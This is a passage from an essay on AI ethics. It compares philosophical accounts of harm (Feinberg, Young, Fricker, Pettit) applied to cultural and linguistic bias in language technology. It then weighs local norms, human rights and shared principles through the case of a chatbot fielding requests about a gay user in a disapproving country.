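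A system that simply works worse for some people is harder to classify. Blodgett and colleagues count this as a representational harm. Bender, a linguist, lists "quality of service" separately and gives the example of speech recognition that works better for some groups. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds "capability fairness", which a language model has if it performs equally well across groups or if the differences are justified. The paper acknowledges that such a measure is some distance from real-world outcomes, but says it is easier to build and predicts that gaps in performance will often lead to harm later. The definition leaves open the hardest question, which is what would justify giving German speakers better translations than Fijian speakers.

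### A setback that is also a wrong

Philosophers of law have a stricter definition, under which one person harms another only by both setting back the other's interests and wronging them. Joel Feinberg gave this definition in *Harm to Others* (1984) to help answer when the state may use criminal law to stop people from doing something. Cohen (2018) quotes it in *Harm* and defends a version of it.

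Feinberg explains in *Harm and Self-Interest* that you have an interest in something if you stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Everyone has an interest in health and enough money, because people need them for almost any goal. Other interests come from long-term aims, such as writing a book or advancing a cause. Merely wanting something doesn't create an interest. A football fan who hasn't placed a bet may badly want the team to win, but usually has no stake in the result.

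This distinction matters for the nudged writer. A novelist who has spent twenty years developing a voice has an interest in her phrasing that an employee asking for leave probably lacks. The distinction also applies to people who never use the technology. A teacher who has devoted her career to keeping a small language alive has a stake in its survival, so a system that drives her students to English could set back her interests.

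The other half of the definition rules out many setbacks. In one of Feinberg's examples, a person so frail that a sneeze could knock them over can't demand that the government stop others from sneezing. The fall is a real setback, but the person who sneezed did nothing wrong. A website's operator could say the same about the prayer if they took reasonable care in choosing the detector.

Cohen's view gives website owners an even stronger defence, because it allows owners to stop others from speaking on their property even if the speech is harmless. If that applies to a newspaper's comment section, the paper could delete the prayer without harming its author, unless it had promised to treat users equally. This seems too permissive, since so much public discussion takes place on websites that somebody owns.

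Cohen also treats harm as an event, regardless of whether the person ends up better or worse off. Suppose a thief secretly takes $1 a day from your account while Warren Buffett happens to deposit $100 a day. After a week you are $693 richer, but the thief has still harmed you. So the time Indian writers saved with GPT-4o doesn't prove that its suggestions were harmless. However, the writers chose to accept those suggestions, and Cohen doesn't count a willing participant's loss as a harm.

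### Worse off than what?

A setback is measured from a baseline, and philosophers disagree about which baseline to use. Cohen gives the example of a woman who is drowning in a lake while someone in a boat turns away. If the baseline is dry land, where people normally are, the person in the boat keeps her below it. If the baseline is her situation when the boat reached her, turning away does not set her back. Cohen prefers the second baseline and concludes that leaving her would be wrong but not a harm. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, quotes the opposite view from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that you harm people by failing in a duty to them, even if they are no worse off than before.

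Consider an Amharic speaker who uses GPT-4o, which needs almost six times as many tokens for her language as for English:

| Baseline | Is she worse off? |
|---|---|
| Having no system at all | No, unless the system replaced something better |
| What other users get | Yes, because English speakers pay less and get faster answers |
| What the company owes her | Only if it owes her more than she gets |

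A system can harm people by replacing something better. If a clinic replaces its Amharic-speaking receptionist with a chatbot that handles Amharic badly, patients are worse off than they would be without the chatbot. Comparing a product with having no system can miss this harm, because almost every product looks harmless when people can choose not to use it. It is also hard to know what would otherwise have existed. Somebody might have built a good Amharic model if the potential customers weren't already using GPT-4o.

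Most studies of language technology compare users with one another, partly because this is easy to do. But a company could close a gap between English and Amharic speakers by making its English service slower and more expensive, which wouldn't help Amharic speakers. A gap is therefore a reason to ask why one group gets worse service, but it doesn't prove that anyone has been harmed.

Comparing her situation with what the company owes her comes closest to what critics of language technology usually mean. But if we have to decide what people owe one another before we can identify a harm, calling something harmful adds little to the argument. Tahzib shows how easily Raz's reasoning adapts to different views, since anyone can name a duty and then say that breaking it harms the people it protects. Someone could use this to defend compulsory seat belts, or even an inquisition that claims to protect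 people's souls.

The same kind of argument can be made about language technology. One person can say that developers have a duty to support every language, so they harm the speakers of any language they ignore, while another can say that developers have a duty to leave small languages alone, so they harm speakers by building tools. Only an independent argument about the duty can settle which is right. Tahzib accepts this and would prefer to argue directly about justice. Other philosophers want a definition of harm that doesn't depend on prior moral judgments. In *Harm*, Rabenberg endorses Ben Bradley's requirement that a theory of harm shouldn't presuppose that harming is wrong.

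Whether unequal service counts as harm depends on what companies owe their users. Blodgett and colleagues cite an anecdote from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about an Apple employee who was working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English for Siri. When the employee asked about African American English, the boss replied that Apple's products were "for the premium market". If companies owe good service only to profitable customers, Apple had no duty to these speakers. Blodgett and colleagues respond that many Black Americans aren't in the premium market because institutions and policies denied them the chance to build wealth. If so, a standard based on purchasing power uses the effects of past injustice to excuse further injustice.

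### Harm without a culprit

Feinberg wrote that only human beings, alone or in groups, can invade an interest, so on this definition every harm must be caused by a person or group. Iris Marion Young's *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) drops that requirement and considers injustices that arise from ordinary rules and habits, even when most people who follow them mean well.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies Young's theory of oppression to AI. Oppression, in Young's sense, limits people's ability to develop and express themselves, and it takes five forms: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Cultural imperialism occurs when a dominant group's experience and culture become the norm, while other groups' perspectives disappear or turn into stereotypes. Its signs are an outlook that passes as common sense and people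 whose own outlook seems odd or deficient in comparison.

Branford and Kraft think that benchmarks can have this effect. Suppose a benchmark is presented as a test of world knowledge, but most of its questions are about the West. A developer who pays for data about West Africa does not score higher for it. Journalists and customers then take the scores as evidence of which model has the most world knowledge. Even people who make benchmarks for their own low-resource languages get more recognition if they imitate the established ones. Branford and Kraft also cite the spread of Perspective's definition of toxicity as an example.

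This harm can occur without anyone intending it. Branford and Kraft call the result an "avoidable structural injustice", the political theorist Maeve McKeown's term for injustices that powerful agents could change but don't. Using this term, they can hold large companies responsible without claiming that the companies designed the system to exclude anyone.

The argument is plausible but mostly conceptual. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men or Western places, but they don't measure whether anybody's ability to develop or express themselves has suffered. It can also be hard to say who the dominant group is. GPT-4's moral judgments matched those of East Asian volunteers about as well as those of English speakers, which doesn't fit a simple account of Western dominance. And a standard may have become the norm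 because it is good, so its origin alone isn't a reason to reject it.

### Being believed and being ruled

A person can also suffer an injustice as someone who knows things. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes two ways this happens. In testimonial injustice, prejudice makes a listener believe a speaker less than they should. In hermeneutical injustice, society lacks a concept people need to understand or explain their own experience, because their group had too little part in creating shared concepts. Fricker's best-known example is a woman whose boss harassed her before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

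Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice fits some of the research on dialect well. Blodgett and colleagues note that American courts have misunderstood or disbelieved witnesses who speak African American English. Similarly, language models convicted hypothetical defendants more often when given a statement in that dialect. The concept fits toxicity detectors less well, since they don't judge whether a comment is true. Fricker also had human listeners in mind, so if a court relied on a model's verdict, it would make more sense to blame the court than the model.

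In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit says that one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices without having to take the other's interests and opinions into account, even if they never do so. An enslaved person with a kind master may suffer little interference but is still not free, because the master could stop being kind tomorrow. Looking for domination therefore means asking what somebody could do to you and whether you could contest it.

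Pettit's account comes closest to the working definition of imposition, which applies when people have no say in a standard and can't easily avoid or change it. On his view, Jigsaw's unannounced retraining of Perspective was a problem even if it made the scores fairer, because commenters couldn't object and probably didn't know. A right of appeal might solve that problem, but a more accurate detector wouldn't.

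Young also used the word "domination", but for people's exclusion from decisions and formal institutions. Branford and Kraft leave this kind of domination aside because showing it properly would require tracing the AI industry's political influence. They do describe "epistemic powerlessness", in which people must rely on benchmark scores they can't check or challenge. This is close to Pettit's concern, although a misleading score doesn't necessarily give anyone the power to interfere in a particular person's choices.

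### The four cases compared

| Account | Prayer scored as toxic | School article left out | Language with no system | Writer nudged towards American phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | Yes, if a place in the discussion counts as an opportunity | No | Only if the technology itself counts as the resource | No, since she saves time |
| Representational harm | Yes, because a group's name counts against the text | Not for one article, but perhaps for a pattern | Yes, if leaving speakers out is enough | Yes, if details of her culture disappear |
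| Setback that is also a wrong (Feinberg) | Only if the site owed the author fairer treatment | No | Only if somebody owed the speakers a system | Probably not, since she accepted the suggestions |
| Cultural imperialism (Young) | Yes | Yes, as part of a pattern | Not directly; marginalisation fits better | Yes |
| Epistemic injustice (Fricker) | Partly, since nobody gets to hear her | Only if it helps to keep her group's ideas out of circulation | Only if speakers lose a chance to be heard | Only if she loses ways to express her experience |
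| Domination (Pettit) | Yes, if she has no appeal and no good alternative | No | No, until people have to use another language | Only if the tool manipulates her or she can't refuse it |

The prayer comes closest to counting as harm under every account, though for different reasons. If the detector had given the prayer a low score and the website had published it, most of the objections would disappear. Pettit's objection would remain, because the site would still have been able to withhold the prayer without giving a reason.

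Young and Feinberg disagree most clearly about the school article. The student doesn't know about the filter, wanted nothing from it and would gain very little if the developer put her article back, so on Feinberg's definition there is no victim. Young objects to the pattern in which writing from professional newsrooms counts as good writing and the student's does not. That objection would be the same if the filter had removed a different article from the same school.

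Including the article might even be the greater harm. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) warn in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* that including marginalised groups' material without their consent can also harm them. A company that copies the article without permission resembles a trespasser who leaves no trace, because the student may never notice. Cohen would count such a trespass as a harm because it sets back the owner's interest in controlling who enters. Healey discusses it as a case of harmless wronging. The comparison holds only if a student has a right to control who trains models on her writing, and people dispute that.

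For the language with no system, the answers depend on whether failing to act can be a harm. Cohen's treatment of the drowning woman suggests that developers who ignore a language harm nobody, even if they ought to help. On Raz's view, developers do harm the language's speakers if they owe those speakers a system. Capability fairness is the easiest test to apply, because it compares languages regardless of who caused the difference. Pettit's account differs because it is about power, and a system that doesn't exist has no power over anyone.

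The nudged writer could have ignored every suggestion, which raises the problem of consent. That freedom matters a great deal to Feinberg and Pettit, but less to Young, since people often accept a norm because it seems natural. The nudging may count as cultural imperialism because GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first as a favourite festival, as if that were the normal answer. What the writer loses also depends on the text. A description of Diwali that leaves out the goddess Laxmi has lost something of the writer's culture, but she may have lost nothing she cares about when the suggestions only smooth the grammar of a request for leave.

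### Harm categories made for AI

These general accounts weren't written with language technology in mind, but some researchers have proposed more specific lists. *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, 2022) describes five harms that can occur when a system's cultural assumptions don't fit the place where people use it. The last column below gives the general account that seems to fit each harm best.

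| Category | Example | Closest account |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural barriers | A vision system doesn't recognise a woomera, an Australian spear thrower | Unequal quality of service |
| Imposing a dominant group's classifications | Developers use their own culture's categories everywhere | Cultural imperialism |
| Safety gaps | A pedestrian detector tested on Western streets fails where people cross roads differently | Setback to interests |
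| Violating cultural values | A chatbot mixes sacred words with profane ones | None of them clearly |
| Cultural erasure | An image generator draws a mosque when someone asks it to symbolise Islam | Representational harm |

The list is useful because it separates problems that people often group together as "Western bias". A safety gap could kill a pedestrian, whereas a missing woomera might only make a caption wrong. A company could also fix one problem without fixing another, since adding more Australian photographs wouldn't change who chose the categories.

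Violating cultural values is the hardest category to classify. Feinberg discussed offence separately from harm, so on his approach a chatbot could shock millions of believers without harming them. A follower of Young might reply that the chatbot treats a secular outlook as normal and religious people as oversensitive. Prabhakaran and colleagues don't choose between such views. Their short position paper contains no measurements, and they list finding ways to measure cultural harms as future work.

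Solaiman and colleagues go further towards treating imposition as a matter of power. Their guide to evaluating AI's effects on society puts "Imposing Norms and Values" under "Concentration of Authority", alongside surveillance and weapons, rather than in its separate category for bias. They argue that using one model worldwide can give a single culture the power to decide what is acceptable in others.

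One example is a model that works best in English, used in a region where most people speak another language. The model gives people a reason to use English and further excludes those who can't. Under several accounts of harm, this could harm the people excluded, since they lose a useful service and may also lose influence. For people who speak English well, the effect is closer to a nudge.

The guide is less helpful on how to detect imposition. Solaiman and colleagues refer readers to tests of cultural values, including surveys like those used to compare chatbots' answers with public opinion in different countries. Those tests can show whose answers a model resembles, but not who controls it or whether anyone can refuse it. A model could match Egyptian opinion while a foreign company kept the power to change the model. To test the claim about authority, researchers would need to find out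 who can alter a model's rules and who is subject to them.

### Exposure is not domination

The sociologist John Tomlinson raised a strong objection to such claims in *Cultural Imperialism* (1991). He argued that the presence of a television programme doesn't show what it does to people, because audiences interpret what they watch. He was replying to the many critics who took the worldwide popularity of American television as evidence that America was dominating other cultures.

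Research on *Dallas*, a soap opera about a Texan oil family, supported this reply. Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz showed an episode to groups in Israel and asked them to retell it, and the groups told it quite differently. Recent immigrants from the Soviet Union, for example, often looked for the message they thought the programme's makers wanted to send. They had watched an American programme without simply absorbing American values.

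The experiment with Indian writers gives Tomlinson some support. The writers rejected most of GPT-4o's suggestions and chose Christmas about as often with the suggestions as without them. A critic who looked only at the model's suggestions would have overestimated its influence on the writers' choices.

The best reply to Tomlinson's objection is that a toxicity detector rates what people write, whereas a television programme doesn't rate its viewers. The woman who wrote the prayer can laugh at the score or explain why it is absurd, but her comment stays hidden. A job applicant whom a model ranks lower because of her dialect is in the same position. Tomlinson's objection works against claims about what people receive from a system, such as suggestions and chatbot answers, but it has little force when an institution uses the system to decide what happens to them.

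Suggestions also leave less room for interpretation than *Dallas* did. A viewer can think about an episode afterwards, but a suggestion appears mid-sentence and, if the writer accepts it, becomes part of the text under her name. Accepted suggestions made up about half of the Indian writers' text. Still, a writer can resist this influence by continuing to type. Calling it domination would require evidence that she can't turn the tool off, or that an employer or teacher penalises her for writing without it.

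### Do researchers say who is harmed?

Most of these accounts are hard to apply without identifying the people affected. In *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) checked whether researchers identified them in 20 papers on cultural bias from 2025. The people affected include direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are still affected by it.

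| What the paper did | Papers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Defined bias concretely | 15 |
| Mentioned harms of existing systems in general | 14 |
| Gave clear moral reasons for its choices | 9 |
| Clearly identified direct stakeholders | 8 |
| Gave specific examples of harm | 7 |
| Clearly identified indirect stakeholders | 2 |

Most of the papers mention harm, but only about a third give a specific example, and most don't say clearly who would use the system. Bhandari also found that 16 of the 20 were vague about how bias affects people's use of the technology. It also matters that the papers leave out indirect stakeholders, such as a teacher whose students give up her language or the target of an undetected insult.

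The review is small, and the percentages are rough. Bhandari did it as a university course project, picked relevant papers until there were enough, and doesn't report that anyone else checked the judgments. Some of those judgments seem generous. For example, one passage Bhandari presents as a good definition of bias only describes how researchers compared job interviews and doesn't say what would count as bias. The 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues found similar vagueness in a much larger set of papers, but the two reviews covered different topics and used different criteria, so we can't tell from them whether the field has improved.

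The study of job interviews is nevertheless one of the clearest in the sample about who might be harmed. As Bhandari describes it, researchers had language models assess anonymous transcripts from 100 British and 100 Indian job seekers. The Indian job seekers got lower scores because of their style of English, while changing the names on the transcripts alone didn't produce bias. If an employer relied on those scores, Indian applicants could lose jobs because of how they speak. An investigator could check hiring records for this.

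## Are some standards rightly applied to everyone?

An Indian applicant who lost a job because of such scores could object to the standard's content, arguing that Indian English is no worse than British English. She could also object to how it was chosen, because nobody who speaks as she does had a say. Letting Indian applicants help write the scoring rules would answer the second objection, but the new rules could still be bad, and people with no right to set rules sometimes set good ones.

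Arguments about universal standards often mix these objections up. Defenders point to a standard's content and critics to its origins, so both can be right. A hard case helps to keep the objections apart. Suppose a company offers its chatbot in a country where most people disapprove of same-sex relationships, and some of its users there are gay. The chatbot receives four requests:

- A young man asks whether it is wrong to love another man.
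- He also asks what could happen to him if people found out.
- His father pastes in some of the young man's messages and asks whether his son is gay.
- A police officer asks the chatbot to search thousands of messages for signs that the writers are gay.

### Following the local norm

A company that doesn't want to impose its own values might tell its chatbot to follow those of the user's country, but the chatbot would first have to know what they are. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that in large international surveys, countries disagree about homosexuality more than about nearly any other moral topic. Several language models in the study missed this, and Qwen and BLOOM even ranked homosexuality among the topics on which countries agree most.

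Newer models also understate the differences between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' answers with people's views of everyday behaviour such as kissing, flirting and swearing. Prompted in the local language, four leading models showed 58% to 82% of the real variation across 16 societies. The same figures imply that English prompts produced only about 40% to 46% of it. Even in the local language, the differences the models showed between societies matched the real ones loosely, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43.

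Errors like these could put the young man in danger. Daryani and colleagues gave models survey questions, including one on whether homosexuality is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). If a chatbot's estimate for the young man's country is too high, the country could seem safer than it is.

Even if the chatbot knew local opinion perfectly, it would still have to decide what to say. It can report that most people disapprove without disapproving itself, and the young man needs an accurate report when he asks what could happen to him. But when the police officer asks for a search, following the majority might mean carrying it out. A rule to "follow the local norm" doesn't distinguish between describing a norm and enforcing it.

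Bui and colleagues gave NLP researchers and anthropologists a similar choice about medicine. Participants could say that an answer should depend only on current science, whatever the language of the question, or that it should refer to medical practice in the culture associated with that language. They could also write their own answer, which seems wise because neither option suits every question. If the young man asks whether being gay is an illness, his language shouldn't affect the answer, but advice about which clinic will treat him decently has to be local.

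### Does "all morality is local" mean "never interfere"?

Some people would defend the local rule on principle. They think that morality differs from one society to another, so outsiders have no business judging. Bernard Williams, in *Interlude* (1972), called this "possibly the most absurd view" in moral philosophy. He broke it into three claims:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
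2. A practice is right for a society if it helps that society to function.
3. Therefore, it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The third claim contradicts the first. If "wrong" can only mean "wrong for a given society", then "it is wrong to interfere" can only mean that interfering would be bad for the society that interferes. People who say "never interfere" mean more than that, and the weaker claim may not be true. They treat non-interference as a rule for everyone, which their own theory doesn't allow.

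Williams adds that if societies really disagree about morality, they can also disagree about how to treat outsiders. Some societies have thought it their duty to convert the whole world. A company that tells its chatbot never to contradict local morality has therefore still adopted a moral standard, and applies it in every country where it does business.

The theory also needs a definition of "a society". A society defined by its values trivially can't survive a change in them, while one defined by its people can usually survive many such changes. Williams mentions Welsh nationalists who sometimes gave the impression that forgetting Welsh would be "literally lethal". He accepts a more moderate claim, that some practices are so closely tied to the rest of a way of life that people who lose them may live on without hope. Evidence of that would matter a great deal to a decision, but would not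 settle it. Someone who says that tolerating gay couples would destroy the country has to show that it would, and then explain why this justifies what happens to the couples.

None of this proves that interfering is right. Williams grants that many societies have interfered without understanding, and often more brutally than the people they were trying to stop. He gives the example of a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder someone. The burglar clearly doesn't have to stay out of it because he is trespassing. Similarly, a company with no authority over a country's morals can still refuse to help its police hunt for gay people. But stepping in gives the burglar no further rights over the house, and it is less clear that the company may tell everyone in the country what to think about marriage.

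People can believe in tolerance without contradicting themselves if they call it a universal principle. They then have to weigh it against other universal principles, such as protecting people from violence.

### Human rights as a floor

Human rights are the best-known candidates for universal principles. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, share the critics' worry that researchers in Western institutions build their own values into global systems, leaving the people affected little room to object. They propose stating the values openly and starting with the rights that every person has from birth. Respect for these rights is "necessary but not sufficient", so communities can add their own values to this minimum.

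Defenders of universal human rights argue that these standards are no longer merely Western. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, included representatives from China, Chile, Lebanon, India and the Soviet Union. Scholars have found support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and people in Indigenous movements and the Arab Spring have claimed them. The political scientist Jack Donnelly calls this "relative universality", meaning that the rights protect widely shared values against threats from modern institutions.

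A minimum standard of this kind gives a fairly clear answer to the police officer. The declaration protects liberty, security and privacy, and the search would threaten all three. National law doesn't settle the matter because, as Prabhakaran and colleagues point out, a country's laws may leave some groups unprotected. Under principles that the UN issued in 2011, businesses as well as governments must respect human rights, which for businesses includes making an informed effort to find out whom a product could hurt.

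The floor doesn't answer the young man's moral question. A preacher can believe gay relationships are sinful and still think the police should leave gay people alone. That is a strength if the aim is a standard that people with different beliefs can share, but it leaves the chatbot without guidance on what to say to the young man.

How far the floor protects gay people is also disputable. The declaration forbids discrimination on grounds including race, sex, language and religion, but it doesn't name sexual orientation, which has to come under "sex" or "other status". A government could say it never agreed to that reading. The best reply is that everyone has a right to privacy and security, so gay people have it without being listed. This is a good argument against arrest and violence, but a weaker one for equal marriage.

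Prabhakaran and colleagues also answer the charge that human rights are a form of neo-imperialism. They accept that Western states have sometimes used human rights for their own ends, but point out that anti-colonial movements used them too, and that people from the Global South helped to demand international protection and build the institutions behind it. This history shows that human rights don't belong to the West, but not how many people agree about a particular right, and the paper cites philosophers and historians on this rather than surveys.

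Human rights can even correct a parochial standard. Researchers on fairness in AI have borrowed heavily from American law and mostly study race and gender. They rarely study discrimination based on religion or language, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives all four equal standing.

People can also share an aim and still object to how someone puts it into practice. WinoQueer, a benchmark for prejudice against LGBTQ+ people, reflects American experience. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a Dutch adaptation, explains that the adapted version needs fresh checking because stereotypes common in American data may not exist in the Netherlands. A gay person in Rotterdam could support the benchmark's purpose but find some of its questions baffling.

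### Who speaks for a culture?

"Most people disapprove" describes a majority, and the young man belongs to his culture as much as they do. If a company asks "the culture" what its chatbot should say, the answer will probably come from people with the standing to speak for that culture.

In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued that anyone who claims rights for a group must consult its women, and that elders or men alone shouldn't represent it. One of her examples is a 73-year-old Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years and left her without an income. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims protested that the court of a mostly Hindu country had no right to interpret Muslim law, and in 1986 the government passed a law that overturned the judgment.

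A reasonable objection to how someone chose a standard can protect a bad standard. The protesters objected to who had made the decision, and that objection had some force in a country where Muslims are a minority. But the new law also changed the content of the decision, and divorced women lost money as a result.

Okin also describes governments using culture as an excuse. Many that signed the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women rejected parts of it, mostly on cultural or religious grounds. No country made such exceptions to the earlier convention on racial discrimination, and cultural arguments for whaling have had less success. If culture is a good reason to exempt a practice from a universal rule, it is odd that the argument succeeds most when the exemption harms women.

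She also criticises the universal standard. Although the 1948 declaration gives women equal rights, she thinks its drafters had men in mind. It mainly protects people from the state, but the men who attack women are often their husbands or fathers. It also protects the privacy and honour of the family, which relatives can invoke to control a daughter. The young man may likewise have more to fear from his father than from the police, so a chatbot that refused to help the officer but helped the father could leave him exposed to the greater danger.

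Okin's critics thought she judged cultures too narrowly and from too far away. They were replying to an earlier essay with the same title, which, according to a review in Times Higher Education, claimed that only Western societies had allowed men and women equal rights. Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, argued that a culture also gives its members a community and a sense of meaning, so its treatment of women shouldn't be the only test. He also warned that a community under constant ridicule or moral blackmail tends to unite in its own defense. A foreign chatbot that lectured the whole country about gay rights might make life harder for the young man by letting his opponents call him a product of foreign influence.

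Parekh's warning is a good reason for outsiders to be careful about how they press for change, but it only weakly supports helping the father. Janet Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, adds that policies meant only to preserve a group can unintentionally restrict its members' rights. A setting that makes a chatbot "respect local values" could do the same.

Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objected that Okin's proposal to include younger women in negotiations "smacks just a little" of divide and rule. But he also pointed out that liberal values are not simply foreign to many post-colonial peoples, which helps her case. If the young man thinks his love life is his own business, he didn't necessarily learn that from Americans.

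### A common language and who pays for it

Okin borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people who can easily leave a situation have more say within it. A wife who can't get a divorce, for example, has little power in her marriage. The young man's position at home likewise depends partly on whether he could manage elsewhere. Knowing English might help him find advice, friends or a job abroad, so a dominant language can free some of the people it is imposed on.

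In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World*, Philippe Van Parijs (2011) makes a broader case for a shared language. He wants English to spread faster, mainly because people who fight injustice need a cheap way to communicate and organise across borders. Robichaud gives two further reasons from the book: a shared language would create a worldwide community whose members have to justify themselves to one another, and it could make redistributing money from the rich to the poor politically possible.

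Van Parijs also thinks that the spread of English is unjust in three ways. Native speakers benefit from other people's effort to learn it without contributing anything. They get better opportunities because a language they learned as children has become more valuable. And privileging English shows less respect for the languages other people identify with. His possible remedies include a tax on English-speaking countries and a ban on dubbing films.

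In an article, *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride*, he proposed that each group should pay in proportion to its benefit:

fair share = total cost × own benefit ÷ everyone's benefit

Suppose a common language is worth 60 to native speakers and 40 to learners, and learning it costs 50. Native speakers should then pay 30 and learners 20, in proportion to their benefits. Learners have already paid all 50, so native speakers owe them 30. However, nobody knows how to measure these benefits.

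Van Parijs compares native English speakers to himself in a home he shared with his father-in-law, who removed the dust before anyone else noticed it. *On the Permissibility of Free-Riding on the Global Lingua Franca* replies that benefiting from this wasn't unfair, because the father-in-law cleaned to suit himself. It argues that benefiting from others' work is unfair only when they cooperate under shared rules to produce something, and that people mostly learn English for their own advantage. The reply seems right about most learners, though it is less convincing when a school or an employer leaves them no choice. It also addresses only the complaint about free-riding, not those about opportunity and respect.

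*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes a Burmese-speaking doctoral student who uses ChatGPT to help write in English. The student has defended this to a sceptical committee, arguing that Western scholars set the terms of academic publishing. ChatGPT makes the English standard easier to meet, but it "doesn't know Burmese well enough" to read or translate the Burmese scholarship that the dissertation needs, so it does much less to bring that work to English readers.

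Good translation could weaken Van Parijs's case for English, since people could communicate easily without sharing a language. Khanna and Li argue that the dominance of English in AI is neither inevitable nor technically necessary. Their claim is increasingly believable for languages that AI serves well, but Burmese speakers would have to wait for better tools.

### Whose history is in a universal?

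Human rights and English both reached much of the world along with colonial power. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) use the term "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They distinguish metropoles, the centres that set norms, from the peripheries that live with them, and they count technology companies among the metropoles. They write that universal ethics often generalises a dominant group's ethics, and they prefer a "pluriversal" approach, in which several traditions and local designs coexist.

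A review of AI ethics guidelines found that Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had too little part in the debate. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows because they didn't see their interests reflected in it. These objections are about how people chose the standards and leave open whether the content was bad.

Hershcovich and colleagues apply the argument to language technology and conclude that representing more cultures in the data is not enough if communities can't put their own goals and values ahead of those of NLP researchers. A company could add thousands of texts from the young man's country, including some by gay writers, and still decide alone what the chatbot is for. Gay users there might care less about a kind answer than about an app that leaves no trace on a phone they share with their family.

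This is the strongest part of the decolonial case, because neither human rights nor better data would fix the problem. But it doesn't cover what to do when members of a community have conflicting goals. Hershcovich and colleagues admit that researchers are in an "impossible position", because they should both preserve cultural values and reduce the harm that some of those values do. They decline to settle the conflict. They advise working with members of the culture, who can best judge what outsiders may challenge, but Okin would ask which members researchers should work with.

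The decolonial argument also relies on some universal standards. Mohamed and colleagues condemn "ethics dumping", in which companies go to places with weaker protection to do what would be unacceptable at home. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its tools on elections in Kenya and Nigeria, partly because data protection law was weaker there. This criticism holds only if Kenyans deserved the same protection as people in Britain.

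Local norms can have a foreign history as well. India's ban on gay sex came from a penal code that the British introduced in 1860, and the country's Supreme Court lifted it for consenting adults in 2018. Language data can have a similar history. In *Modeling the Sacred*, Hutchinson (2024) examined 88 NLP papers that mention the Bible and found that 48% concerned Indigenous languages. An early version of one dataset had significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of its 498 languages. Many Bible translators had hoped to win converts. A model that learned a small language mainly from their translations might present a missionary's view of sex as the community's own, although nobody seems to have tested this.

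The community may have held that view sincerely for generations, so its origin doesn't make it any less theirs. The same is true of human rights. A standard's origin is a reason to ask who chose it and who gained from it, but it can't show whether the standard is right. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against crude divisions between "the West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed.

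### Principles that people accept for different reasons

Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, looks for shared principles that avoid imposing values on people. He asks whether there is a fair way to choose such principles, and considers three possible ways, rather than trying to find the true moral theory. Even if someone found that theory, he argues, reasonable people would still disagree, and building it into AI would impose it on those who weren't convinced.

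People can agree on a principle for different reasons, an idea called overlapping consensus that Gabriel takes from the philosopher John Rawls. One person supports human rights because life is sacred, another because rights limit suffering. In the hard case, a devout neighbour and a gay atheist could both oppose the police search, since the neighbour may remember when the police searched for believers.

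**The veil of ignorance.** Rawls also asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know who they would be or what they would believe. Someone who might turn out to be the young man would probably rule out the search, because prison is much worse than a police officer's disappointment. They might also turn out to be the father, so they would want the chatbot to treat him with respect. A believer can object that the veil hides the conviction that matters most to them, so it isn't neutral between faith and doubt.

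**Adding up opinions.** If a chatbot combined everyone's preferences, it would include many about how other people live. Gabriel gives the example of beliefs about other people's sexuality, and warns that counting them automatically could restrict those people's freedom. If 95% of the country disapproves of the young man's relationship, a simple count would let them outvote him about his own life. Theorists have also proved that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few apparently mild conditions at once.

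Gabriel allows that AI might follow a society's own principles of justice if those principles have the right kind of support. A majority's disapproval of a minority probably wouldn't qualify, since the minority doesn't share it. He also thinks some practices are too oppressive to accept, no matter how popular they are.

Gabriel finds human rights promising but doesn't claim that a global agreement on AI exists. A review of 84 ethics codes found that they converged on words like "fairness" and "transparency" but disagreed about what the words required. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes. Rights not to suffer harm have wide support but give little guidance, and the rights that give more guidance, such as rights to health care and other goods, have less support. He concludes that talk of consensus may be "premature". His later support for human rights isn't independent of the paper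 by Prabhakaran and colleagues, because he is one of its four authors.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes the idea further by seeking principles that come from fair public deliberation and that people actively endorse. This is more demanding than asking what people would accept in a thought experiment, because real people may reject the principles.

Applied to the four requests, the search for shared principles gets quite far:

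| Request | Answer that people with different moralities could probably accept | Who might still object |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's search | Refuse, because it exposes people to prison or violence over their private lives | A government that considers its law legitimate |
| The father's question about his son | Decline to guess, and offer to help him talk to his son | A father who thinks that families have no secrets |
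| "What could happen to me?" | Describe the law and people's attitudes accurately | Officials who want to hide how the law works |
| "Is it wrong?" | Possibly none | Somebody, whatever the chatbot says |

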